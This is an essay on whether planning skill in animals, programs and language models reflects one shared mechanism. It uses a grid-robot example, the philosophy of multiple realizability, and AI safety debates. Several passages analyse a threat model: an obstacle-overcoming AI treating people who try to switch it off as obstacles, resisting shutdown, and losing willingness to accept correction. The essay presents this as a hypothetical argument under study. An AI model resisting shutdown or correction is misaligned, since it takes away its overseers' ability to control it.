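# Does "general planning skill" name one mechanism or many?

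## What a claim of general planning skill says

Planning means choosing actions by their expected contribution to a goal several steps ahead. A traveller who books an early train to catch an evening ferry is planning, and so is a chess player who gives up a pawn now for an attack ten moves later. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists use similar terms for this behaviour. *Subgoaling* is aiming first at an intermediate state because it helps to reach the final goal, as the traveller does by heading for the station. *Obstacle detection* is registering that the current course of action will not reach the goal, as when the traveller sees that the train is cancelled. *Replanning* is changing the course of action while keeping the goal, for example by taking a coach to the same ferry.

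People now attribute planning skill to rats, crows, chess programs and language models as well as to one another. Such a claim is a functional description. It covers what a system does or achieves but leaves open the mechanism, meaning the parts and operations that produce the behaviour, and their organisation. Two observers can agree that a crow, a child and a computer program all replan, but disagree completely about whether anything inside the three is alike.

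That disagreement matters for prediction. If the same component does a system's planning in every domain (a shared mechanism), good planning in a video game is a reason to expect good planning in a laboratory, but it is poor evidence if the system plans with separate components, each with its own training history.

This matters a good deal in AI safety, where an influential argument starts from the skill of getting past obstacles. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a short version in 2023. Language models of the time did badly on long projects, such as large and novel pieces of engineering, and showed little that looked like wanting anything. Soares held that these were more or less the same fact. The world is too large to observe in full and keeps producing surprises, so success in a long project probably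 takes a "robust generalist wrench-remover", a system that understands each obstacle, finds a way past it and returns to the same target. A system that took up a new target at every setback would not reliably reach the original one. Language models have since become far better at long tasks, but the link Soares drew between the two traits does not depend on their doing badly.

Soares uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about internal states. In an example Soares borrowed from a colleague, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares concludes that the outcome such a system pursues need not be the one its makers trained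 it to pursue, much as humans invented birth control although evolution had selected them for having descendants. Soares also concludes that a system good at overcoming obstacles would treat people who try to switch it off as obstacles.

Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, replied that adapting to obstacles is not the kind of wanting that matters for risk. A language model asked how to achieve X will propose methods and adjust them when something gets in the way, and it will do the same for Y, so whoever writes the request controls the target. The argument for danger requires a system that keeps a target of its own across requests, and Christiano accused Soares of conflating the two senses of "want". He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things in the dangerous sense, but he attributed this to training that rewards them across many contexts, not to long tasks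 as such.

Another participant in the same discussion located the skill in the combination of a language model and the software around it. In many AI agents, ordinary software written by people runs a loop that prompts the model for a plan, has it criticise the plan, carries out a step and prompts it again. The agent as a whole replans, and people know why, because they wrote the part that returns it to the target. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could not tell whether the replanning came from the loop or from the model inside it.

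### A delivery robot with three programs

A toy example shows how little we learn about a system's internal workings from the word "replans". A delivery robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a five-by-five grid. It must get from the bottom left corner to the top right. This takes at least eight moves, four right and four up, which can be made in 70 different orders. Suppose the robot has made four moves and is on the centre square when somebody puts a crate on the square to its right. Three versions of the robot run three different programs.

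Program A has a map and searches it before every move. It marks the free squares one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until the marks reach the target, and then takes the first step of the shortest route. Program B looks up each move in a stored table that pairs every situation with an action. A situation consists of the positions of the robot (25 possibilities), the target (24) and one blocked square (23), which makes 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 entries, plus 600 for when no square is blocked. Somebody worked out the right move for each entry in advance, perhaps by running Program A. Program C has no map or table. It compares its own position with the target's and moves in whichever direction has more distance left, or to the right if the two are equal. If that square is blocked, it takes the other move that brings it closer. If both are blocked, it steps onto any free neighbouring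 square.

With the crate in place, all three robots go up instead of right and arrive after eight moves. They also take eight moves if somebody puts the crate on any of the 23 squares between the two corners before the start. A spectator would describe all three as noticing an obstacle and replanning. By the strict definition, only Program A plans as it goes, because only A chooses a move by where it leads several steps later. B repeats the results of planning that somebody did earlier, and C only ever chooses the next square.

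Two crates pull them apart. Program A copes as before. Program B has no entry for the situation and gives no move at all. Program C, surprisingly, does well: of the 253 ways to place two crates before the start it gets through 245, and in two of the eight failures the crates shut off a corner so that no route exists. What defeats C is a pocket. In this plan S marks the start, T the target and # a blocked square:

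```
. . . . T
. . # # .
. . . # .
. . # # .
S . . . .
```

C reaches the middle of the U-shaped wall in four moves. Both squares nearer the target are blocked, so it steps back out. The pocket is then the best square within reach, so it steps in again and repeats this forever. Program A goes around the wall along the edge of the floor in eight moves.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated three ways to describe an information processor. A computational description states the problem it solves, an algorithmic description states the procedure it uses, and an implementational description states how that procedure is physically carried out. "Gets to the target around a crate" is a computational description, and it is true of A, B and C. They differ at the algorithmic level, although all three could run on the same chip. Multiple realizability is the philosophical term for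 this possibility that systems with different mechanisms fit the same functional description. A computational description also has to state the range of situations it covers, because the three programs solve the same problem on floors with one crate but not on all floors. Anyone who tests only single crates and then reports that the robot can replan has left out this range, which is needed to predict what the robot will do on other floors.

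Soares has an answer to Program B. Suppose a biologist's plan for a long series of experiments had to be written in advance, with a next test specified for each possible result. The plan would soon be too large for any memory to hold, and writing it would mean thinking through every result that never occurs. Reasoning about each result as it comes in is a way of compressing the plan. The robot example shows the same growth. In a room of 25 squares, a table for two crates needs 151,800 entries, and a table for every possible arrangement of crates needs about five billion. So a system that succeeds across a large and surprising world is not looking up its moves in a list of everything that could happen.

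This rules out B but not C, which stores almost nothing, never looks ahead, and handles nearly all the two-crate floors. Whether many such rules could add up to success on long tasks was one of the subjects of a 2021 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. As Shah summarized it for a newsletter, Yudkowsky's argument was that the simplest way to produce plans that change the world is to forecast, weigh expected consequences, consider possible obstacles and search for routes around them, and that "long lists of shallow heuristics" are unlikely to be enough. Shah agreed that high-impact plans need such reasoning, but expected AI systems to develop it gradually, as their heuristics became less shallow. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind. If Shah is right, there may be no clear point at which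 a system stops being like Program C and starts being like Program A.

### The work and the engine

Yudkowsky had already argued the matter at length with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021, with Soares as moderator. A commenter on the published transcript made a distinction relevant to claims of planning skill, between two senses of "consequentialist". The first is an "outcome pump", a system that reliably brings the world into some narrow set of states, as judged by outside observers who consider what else could have happened. The second is a system that keeps its beliefs up to date, predicts the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them. A system that is good at choosing this way will also be an outcome pump, provided its goals are within reach. The commenter understood Yudkowsky's side to also claim that choosing by expected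 consequences is the only way to be an outcome pump.

The comment itself includes counterexamples. A fire turns a wide range of starting conditions into the same end state, and a black hole does so even more reliably, but neither predicts anything. Neither is a good basis for a general argument, because nobody can direct either one toward a different outcome. The converse might still hold for pumps that somebody can direct at one target after another.

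Yudkowsky rejected the distinction, or at least its order of importance, and advised people to "understand the work before understanding the engines". On this view, nearly everything that matters follows from how powerfully a system steers outcomes, and the question of how it does so can wait. Yudkowsky compared this to thermodynamics, where a limit on the efficiency of heat engines holds whatever the pistons look like. The commenter wondered whether people had instead arrived at the abstract notion of work by thinking hard about particular engines. Kumar was later asked whether it matters that a trained model is internally an optimiser, a system that searches for the option scoring highest on some measure. In *All of Ramana Kumar's Comments + Replies*, Kumar sided with Yudkowsky on the priority, writing that if a model is "robustly able to achieve things, it doesn't matter how". Kumar added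 that it might prove impossible to achieve things without the structure of an optimiser, and called that unresolved. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved theorems about when behaviour implies structure.

### Handaxes and theorems

In the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky makes a claim about the mechanisms behind planning as well as a functional claim about what planning does. Ngo asked why a system could not become superhuman at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the wider world. Yudkowsky answered that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning their ancestors applied to chipping handaxes and dealing with one another, and that anyone who knew the details would find it more plausible that skill at theorems brings skill at handaxes and at manipulating people. Yudkowsky added that mathematics is full of goals, since people prove subtheorems on the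 way to theorems. The suggestion is that the same capacity sets subgoals in a proof and on a hunt.

Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy about cars. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common that a training process that solves one has nearly solved the other. Part of the evidence that mathematics and hunting are similarly related was that people can design cars despite having no "Car Design Cortex" alongside their visual cortex and cerebellar cortex. Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which had a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had thought necessary and carried over to more domains. The economist Robin Hanson had expected machines to need separate training for many particular domains. Another argument was that a hard problem breaks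 up into many subproblems, and a training process is likely to find one set of overlapping patterns that works for all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

The car example makes this argument seem stronger than it is. One reader of the dialogue asked whether anybody could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so any creature in our position that proved them would have to use abilities it already had for other purposes. The reuse of human abilities shows that one possible mind works this way, but it is weaker evidence about a network that engineers train on theorems directly. GPT-3 is also questionable evidence, because Yudkowsky described it in the same conversation as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. If shallow patterns can spread across many domains, breadth alone doesn't indicate a deep shared mechanism.

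Ngo's main doubt was that people who don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities will tend to "lump them together as one thing". Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and said that someone who knew nothing of the visual and auditory cortex would be much too ready to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. But Yudkowsky thought an opposite bias weighed more, because people who don't know what proving theorems and making handaxes have in common will imagine the skills to be more separable than they are. Both biases come from not knowing the underlying mechanisms, and the dialogue gives no measure of which is larger.

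Ngo then described two kinds of system that would break the link. One was a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than any human being and understands little else. The other was an agent trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason in very general ways within that span but forget what it was doing over a week or a month, because keeping track over long periods is a separate skill that nobody had trained. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model whose attention window, as Yudkowsky recalled, had grown from about 380 tokens (units of text) in training to about 4,000 in use. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising and a hundredfold one only a little surprising. Both therefore accepted that a skill can extend beyond the range it was trained on, but they disagreed about how many separate skills there are, which a result about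 window length does not settle.

Yudkowsky conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a system proving a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast stock of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without ever grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* takes as a starting point that AI had met several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected the task to require. People have therefore been wrong before when they inferred that only a general planner could do something. Ngo later wrote that he could not tell why Yudkowsky found the idea of consequentialism so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its details better, or might be more willing to trust such high-level abstractions.

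### What each claim can carry

Some of the alarming conclusions do not depend on the mechanism. If a system achieves its target despite a very wide range of obstacles, including determined people with access to the power supply, then those people will fail to stop it, whether it searches like Program A or follows a huge set of rules like Program C. The danger of a plan that somebody else carries out does not depend on the mechanism either. Yudkowsky told Shah that AI systems able to advance the hardest safety research would be dangerous because of the power of that work, however narrow their methods.

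People will have to decide whether to worry about a powerful system resisting shutdown before they have seen one defeat a real attempt. Their evidence will come from ordinary obstacles, such as failed software builds, missing files and changed instructions, and they will have to judge whether shutdown is another obstacle of the same sort. Someone who had seen Program C get past hundreds of arrangements of crates would have wrongly expected it to get past the U-shaped wall. So although Soares stated the argument in behavioural terms, applying it to a new kind of obstacle relies on some view about what produced the old successes. Christiano points to a further gap in his reply, since even a mechanism that gets past every obstacle may serve whatever target the user names.

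Other conclusions depend on a shared mechanism from the start. The clearest example is the claim that nobody can confine planning skill to one domain, so a system trained to superhuman level on mathematics, or on answering questions, will have acquired most of what it needs to run a campaign in the physical world. Reliable success at mathematics does not imply this, but it would follow if the component that sets subgoals in proofs also set them in every other domain. Yudkowsky's forecast to Shah also depends on a shared mechanism. Yudkowsky expected skill at steering outcomes to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones, but did not expect a system's willingness to accept correction to carry over with it. Shah agreed that training a robot only on blue cars would not make it bad at driving red ones, but could not see why the skill should generalise so dependably when the willingness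 to accept correction should not.

"Confine" can also mean two things here, limiting what a system does or limiting what it could do after a small change, and a shared mechanism bears on them differently. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* gives an example of the first. Chess programs consider only legal moves, so they never hack their way out of the game or taunt their opponents, yet they play far beyond human strength. Yudkowsky was worried about the second. An AI might only ever drive red cars and never need blue ones, but still be very close to driving blue ones if its internal processing turned in that direction.

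Program A's skill transfers only to tasks very close to its original one. To have A deliver in another building, someone only has to load the new floor plan, whereas B needs a new table and C will do well until it meets a pocket. But if a guard has locked the only door, A can only determine that there is no route. Persuading the guard to open it would take a model of how guards respond to what people say, which A's search doesn't supply.

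## Philosophical arguments about categories with many mechanisms

Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about how far a finding about one member of a functional category extends to other members. Most discussed pain, because they wanted to know whether mental states are states of the brain, but the arguments apply to planners with little change.

### Hunger, thirst and money

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory were true, a single such state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The same would have to hold for every other psychological state, so the theory would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought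 a difference of this kind overwhelmingly probable, though he granted that evolution sometimes produces nearly the same structure twice, as it did with the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. Such states can be described with a table that gives the probability of each next state and movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. On his hypothesis, a creature feels pain because it has the right sort of table and is receiving the right sort of input. Either nerve cells or silicon chips could carry out the table. Philosophers call any physical system that fits a functional description a *realizer* of it.

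Putnam's table describes a system much more fully than the word "planner" does. Two systems with the same table have the same chances of doing any given thing in any situation. "It replans" describes only a small part of what a system does, so delivery robots with three different programs could all fit it. Putnam held that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical detail.

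Putnam also noticed that part of the similarity comes from the way people apply words. People call an animal thirsty only if it looks for something to drink and stops looking after it has drunk, so all thirsty animals behave alike in this respect. In the same way, people say a crow is replanning only if it changes its method but keeps the same goal. The fact that all replanners do this therefore follows from how people use the word and is not a discovery about replanners.

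Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, built on Putnam's point to defend psychology as an independent science. Many philosophers expected psychology and economics to reduce to physics eventually. Each psychological or economic category would match one physical category, and the laws of physics would then yield the laws of the other sciences. Fodor's counterexample was Gresham's law, which holds that if two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. Money can be shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering all payments would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Fodor called such a description "wildly disjunctive" and saw no chance that it would match a physical category. Economists can still state and test Gresham's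 law, whatever the money is made of.

Fodor expected laws of this sort to have exceptions. Each realizer of the law's first term normally causes some realizer of its second term, through a physical process that may differ from case to case. When one occasionally does not, the explanation is at the physical level. "A planner that meets an obstacle finds another way to its goal" might be a law with exceptions, and the robot that steps in and out of a pocket forever would be one exception. Fodor's account lets us explain this failure after it happens, but to predict it we would need to know which program the robot runs.

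Gresham's law is also an unusually favourable example. It depends on what people do with things they value, and the people who hoard shells, coins and cheques are much alike even though the objects differ. Crows, chess programs and language models have no obvious common factor like this.

### Jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim accepted for the sake of argument that psychological categories have many realizers, and concluded that psychology then cannot be one unified science. His main example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of samples of jade have all been green, so everybody takes "jade is green" for a well-supported law. We then learn from the records that every sample was jadeite. The records strongly support "jadeite is green" but provide no evidence about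 nephrite, even though every sample was jade.

Kim argued that jade is not projectible. A category is projectible if finding a property in some members is a reason to expect it in the next. The philosopher Ned Block retells the argument with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996). Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis and failed none. All of them belong to the category "people with arthritis or lupus". If this category were projectible, these cases would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in it, including people with lupus, none of whom took it. They don't support that claim, and Kim's explanation is that the category is not projectible.

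A category described with "or" can still support generalization. Emeralds can be divided into African and non-African ones, and green African emeralds are still evidence about the others, because all emeralds are alike in the relevant respects. Generalizing from one group to the other becomes a problem when the two differ in whatever produces the property.

Kim then applied the argument to pain. If pain has one realizer in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then being in pain amounts to being in one of three states. If psychologists showed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, they would have no reason to expect the same of Martians, because the effect in people comes from the wiring of the human brain. Kim accused his opponents of inconsistency. Fodor, for example, had declared the list of realizers unfit for laws but treated pain, which picks out exactly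 the same cases, as fit for them. Kim instead proposed local sciences, one for human pain, one for reptilian pain and so on. He added that even a science of human psychology is possible only because humans happen to be physically similar enough.

One can construct the same case for planners. A tester takes a thousand delivery robots that can each get around a single crate and puts them on a floor with a U-shaped wall. They all reach the target, and the tester then learns that they all search a map. If the next robot moves in whichever direction brings it closer to the target, the thousand successes are not evidence that it will get out of the U, even though it also belongs to the category "robots that replan around a crate".

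Kim also allowed that one system might have alternative mechanisms for the same function. Terence Horgan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, went further and thought one mental state might have very different realizers within one person at a single moment. This possibility matters most for the question of transfer. A person may plan chess moves and dinners by different mechanisms, just as jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that share the name "jade". Years of good chess would then be evidence about the person's future chess but not about how well they plan dinners.

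Kim's example depends on a biased sample, however. If the tester had drawn the thousand robots at random from a very large warehouse and all had succeeded, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand of the other robots there would get stuck, whatever programs they run. A random sample makes up for ignorance of mechanisms, but only for the population it came from, so it would not support predictions about robots designed next year.

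### Open and closed lists

Fodor replied to Kim in a 1997 paper. As Block reports it, he argued that Kim's comparison of pain to jade worked only because it ignored a difference between them. The list of materials that could be jade is closed. Only jadeite and nephrite qualify, and glass altered to look and behave like jade would still be glass. The list of physical states that could be pain is open, because a creature with a silicon brain could feel pain even if none ever has.

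Block thinks the difference helps Kim. If evidence does not carry over from one item on a short, complete list to another, it is even less likely to carry over to items that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a tester can sample the closed collection of robots in the warehouse, but "planner" also covers systems that nobody has built, and no sample could include their mechanisms.

Fodor's other answer appealed to the record of the sciences. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, quotes him as holding that the existence of sciences such as economics is evidence of reliable regularities with physically varied mechanisms. Fodor admitted that he did not know why there should be any such regularities, or even how to think about the question. Loewer considers this a serious weakness. If the laws of physics settle how every particle moves, it would be very strange for the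 particles in an economy to follow Gresham's law as well, unless physics somehow accounts for that too. Loewer argues against the view that such laws are something over and above physics, and contrasts it with a milder view, on which the regularities are due to physics but scientists can confirm them independently. For example, a biologist may have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without any idea how fundamental physics makes them true.

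The milder view is enough for studying planning. We could trust a generalisation about planners before anyone had explained it, if it held up repeatedly in systems with very different mechanisms. Even a thousand tests of one kind of planner would not justify that trust.

### Why different planners might be alike

Block accepted much of Kim's reasoning but doubted that the realizers of a psychological category have nothing in common. His "Disney Principle" holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of building a thing that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but in the real world anything that does so needs more structure than a teacup. Block guessed that a thinker could not be entirely liquid or gas, and that it might have to be either a system that applies explicit rules, like a digital computer, or a large network of simple connected units.

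He added that natural selection, learning and deliberate design push towards similar solutions. Evolution has produced eyes more than once. Each generation of schoolchildren learns fractions in different ways but reaches the same understanding. Pens work on various principles, but all are made of materials that don't dissolve in ink. Alone, these pressures produce only superficial similarities, like those among pens, which nobody expects to support a deep science. The similarities go deeper when few designs can work. Every eye, for example, has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough to do that.

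Selection favours whatever does the job, so Block expected more similarity in design than in physical realization. His example came from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space, both for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. Block would therefore expect to find it in the next evolved creature we encounter, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

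By contrast, some Second World War pilots in unpressurised planes felt again the pain of old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for hand and cheek lie side by side. We can't count on finding either effect in a creature with a very different nervous system.

So Block would say that pain is projectible to some degree for every property, but much more for some properties than for others. Similarly, finding a million green pieces of jadeite gives us a slight reason to expect nephrite to be green, because people count both as jade partly for their appearance and there are a limited number of ways to produce that appearance.

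Something similar holds for planners. A system that looks six steps ahead with 30 options at each step faces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of actions. When the numbers are much larger than this, no planner with limited time can examine every sequence, so people, rats and chess programs probably all leave most of them unexamined. But they may leave out different ones. If a particular chess player tends to overlook backward moves, that gives us little reason to expect a program to overlook them.

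Block gives two warnings about this kind of reasoning. Nobody knows how tight nature's limits are, and it is easy to invent stories about what selection would favour. Somebody running from a bear on a sprained ankle does better to ignore the ankle, even though it seems obvious that pain should seize a creature's attention so that it deals with the damage. Similarly, one can easily argue that any good planner would keep its goal through every setback, and also that any good planner would drop a goal once it required too much sacrifice.

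Marion Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, objects that similar selection pressures support very few predictions in any case. If two eyes have only their function in common, a biologist can predict only that both respond to light, which was already known. Godman borrows a contrast from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Scientists value categories like "horse", whose members share many properties beyond those by which people recognise them, including many that nobody has discovered yet. White horses have only their whiteness in common beyond what all horses share.

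According to Godman, this richness in biology usually comes from common descent. A study of one moth's wings supports many predictions about the wings of other moths and few about the wings of eagles, because the last common ancestor of moths and eagles had no wings. Ruth Garrett Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* similarly argues that if psychological terms stand for functional properties that can be realized in many ways, there can be no single science of human, ape, Martian and robot psychology. On this view, even if a crow and a chess program are both planners, studying one supports few predictions about the other, as with the wings of moths and eagles.

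### When two mechanisms count as different

Both sides so far have largely agreed that psychological categories have many realizers. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro denied that this is common. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, describes Shapiro as trying to protect psychology and biology from the consequences of that denial. Shapiro counts realizers as different only if they differ in ways that matter to the function. A red corkscrew and a blue one do not count as two ways of removing corks. Neither do a steel one and an aluminium one that work alike, since the metal only has to be rigid enough. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a rack and two wings do count, because they pull the cork by different means.

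Under Shapiro's test, a map-searching program on a silicon chip and a clerk who carries out the same search with pencil and paper are one kind of planner, because ink and silicon make no difference to how the search finds a route. The map-searcher and the robot that always moves closer are two kinds, even if they run on identical chips. Shapiro drew a dilemma from such cases. If a category's realizers don't differ in relevant ways, the category has only one mechanism. If they do, there will be little to say about all of them beyond the description that grouped them, just as there is little to say about all corkscrews beyond the fact that they remove corks.

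William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related complaint in 1999 about comparing things at unequal levels of detail. Philosophers who say that an octopus and a human share a psychological state describe the state coarsely, as hunger or pain, but describe the brains cell by cell and find that they differ. Hunger also differs at that level of detail, since octopuses and people seek food, eat it and stop eating in different ways. The brains may have plenty in common when described more coarsely. Neuroscientists rely on such similarities when they study the visual system of macaque monkeys to learn about human vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bechtel and Mundale argued that such research assumes a common mechanism across species, and that its success is evidence for one.

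"Planner" is a very coarse description, so finding that a crow's brain and a computer have different parts shows little about whether they share a planning mechanism. A fairer comparison would describe their planning in similar detail, including how many steps ahead each system looks, which obstacles it misses, and how much longer it takes when the problem has one more step. If two systems make the same unusual mistakes and slow down at the same points, they are much more likely to share a procedure.

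### Sketches and models

A psychologist might explain planning by dividing it into smaller jobs, such as holding the goal, predicting the results of actions, comparing the prediction with the goal, and proposing a subgoal when they don't match. Philosophers call such a division a *functional analysis*. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. It explains the behaviour only if the system has parts that do these jobs, and research on the parts can prove it wrong or fill in its details. Daniel Weiskopf and other defenders of psychology's independence replied that a good model can explain without being a sketch of this sort, because one item in the model may correspond to activity spread over many physical parts, each of which also does other work.

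Both sides could reject the four-part analysis for the robot that always moves closer to its target. The analysis fits the robot's behaviour on floors with a single crate, but no part of the robot proposes subgoals, so Piccinini and Craver would call the analysis a false sketch. Weiskopf could also reject it, because it wrongly predicts that the robot will back out of a U-shaped wall and go around. The two sides disagree about a system that passes every behavioural test although no separate part of it does any of the four jobs. A neural network whose units all contribute to everything it does might be such a system.

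Weiskopf held that a functional category can be scientifically legitimate if it plays a role in a range of well-confirmed models. Godman objects that the generalisations such a category supports are built into the models. If a model of planning includes a component that proposes subgoals, then every system that fits the model will propose subgoals, so predicting this adds no information.

The dispute matters in practice to a researcher who has confirmed the four-part model of a system at chess and wants to know whether it also describes the system's laboratory work. By Weiskopf's standard, the model could apply to both, but the researcher would have to confirm it again in the laboratory. On Piccinini and Craver's approach, the researcher could also look for the part that proposes subgoals in chess and check whether the same part is used in the laboratory.

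### Four grounds for extending a finding

The debate suggests four grounds for expecting a finding about one planner to hold for another. They are easy to confuse, because people can express each by saying that both systems are planners.

A finding that holds for every replanner may follow from the definition of replanning. Suppose a researcher sees a crow fail to lift the lid of a box, try the back instead, and get the food it wanted at the start. The researcher can be certain that every other replanner also keeps its goal while changing its method, because that is what replanning means. This prediction holds for every replanner, however it is built, but only because it adds nothing to the definition. It doesn't help predict whether the crow will also replan when the obstacle is a rival bird, because the definition applies there only if the crow does replan.

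Different mechanisms may share a feature because the task requires it. Suppose a lamp at the entrance to a corridor shows whether to turn left or right at a fork further on. The lamp can't be seen from the fork, and the fork always looks the same. If a robot turns the correct way every time, something must carry the information from the entrance to the fork, because a robot in exactly the same state and surroundings could not reliably turn left after one signal and right after the other. The same argument applies to a rat or a child who passes the test, whatever the mechanism, and unlike the definition, it supports a conclusion about what happens between the signal and the turn. But it applies only to systems that succeed, and it leaves open whether the information is in the robot's memory, its posture or a scratch it made on the floor. It also gives no reason to expect that the robot would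 cope with ten lamps and ten forks.

The systems may share an origin or training. Suppose two firms start with copies of the same language model, and one trains its copy further on bookkeeping and the other on chemistry. A tester finds that the bookkeeping model always repeats a failed step three times before it tries anything else. Nothing in the definition of planning or the demands of bookkeeping would suggest exactly three repeats, but the tester has a fair reason to look for the same habit in the chemistry model. A shared origin is a basis for predicting such arbitrary quirks, including ones nobody has noticed yet.

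The argument from shared origin applies only within a family of models, and it weakens as the members change. Godman notes that in most four-limbed animals the gaps between the digits form because the tissue there dies, but in salamanders and their relatives the digits grow at a different rate from the tissue between them. The digits still share an ancestor, but because they form differently, they have much less else in common. Heavy retraining could likewise leave one of the models with much less in common with the other. But models can also share origins through teaching. Godman argues that traditions keep their content as they pass between speech, writing and gesture. A third model that learned from the same manuals as the other two might therefore have picked up some of the same planning routines, even if another firm built it from scratch.

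The systems may share a component. A warehouse robot and a video game character might use the same route-finding code, which fails on any route longer than 255 steps. Anyone who traces the robot's failures to this limit can predict that the game character will also fail on long routes, even though the two have nothing else in common. This holds even if they run on different hardware. Block points out that a fault in a program appears on every computer that runs it, while a fault caused by vibration depends on the machine.

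The same reasoning applies to a single system in two domains. If one component proposes subgoals in both its chess and its laboratory work, then damaging the component should harm both, and training that improves it for chess should help in the laboratory. The prediction covers only the component's contribution. The game character may still walk into a wall because its map is wrong, and a system with excellent subgoals may still fail in the laboratory because it knows no chemistry. This ground also requires more evidence than the others. Two separate components could also produce good performance in both domains, so somebody has to find the shared component and show that changing it alters the system's performance in both.

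## Theorems that infer internal structure from behaviour

Showing that one component does a system's planning in two domains normally requires looking inside the system. Some theorists have asked whether good enough behaviour would make this unnecessary. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. On one definition Garrabrant suggested, a system with an agent-like architecture has a goal and a world model (information that can be used to predict the effects of actions in an environment), and it searches its possible outputs for one that should lead to the goal.

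Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a counterexample to the implication, even though such a table could, like the delivery robot's, store the right action for every situation and do no searching. He argued that something had to produce the table, and perhaps only an agent-like architecture could find one that behaves so well. A program that prints every possible table is no counterexample either, since somebody still has to pick out the good one. The longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

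A reader asked Garrabrant about the Sphex wasp, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp might not be an agent, or it might be part of a larger agent that includes the evolution of its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted a definition of agent-like architecture wide enough to include evolution. This breadth makes the conjecture easier to defend but less useful for prediction. If evolution did the searching, that search is over and won't help this wasp with an obstacle its ancestors never met. To predict whether a system will replan in a new situation, we need to know whether it can search now.

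In 2022 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, stated a version about the system itself. He conjectured that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, and he wanted these to be separate parts. The search process would receive a problem and a goal, return a plan, and exchange almost nothing else with the rest of the system. Wentworth said in advance that he would not accept proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, or proofs that assume a world with no hidden states.

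In early 2024, Alex Altair led a small team that tried to develop a theorem of this kind. They imagined running every possible policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) in a wide range of environments and discarding those that scored badly. They would then limit the length of each policy's description, which would remove lookup tables because their descriptions are far longer than those of other policies. The team hoped to prove that the remaining policies must have a high degree of agent structure, measured from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

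They could not say how to measure that degree and left open how to score policies, so Altair did not even call the result a conjecture. The range of environments also matters a great deal. In mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always finds the exit without doing anything that resembles planning.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about an agent's world model, not its search process. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent always sees exactly which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

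A goal here is a list of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest list. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, is the largest proportion by which its chance of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.5 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n. Whoever sets the goal supplies all the subgoals, so the agent need not do any subgoaling, in the sense of choosing helpful intermediate states.

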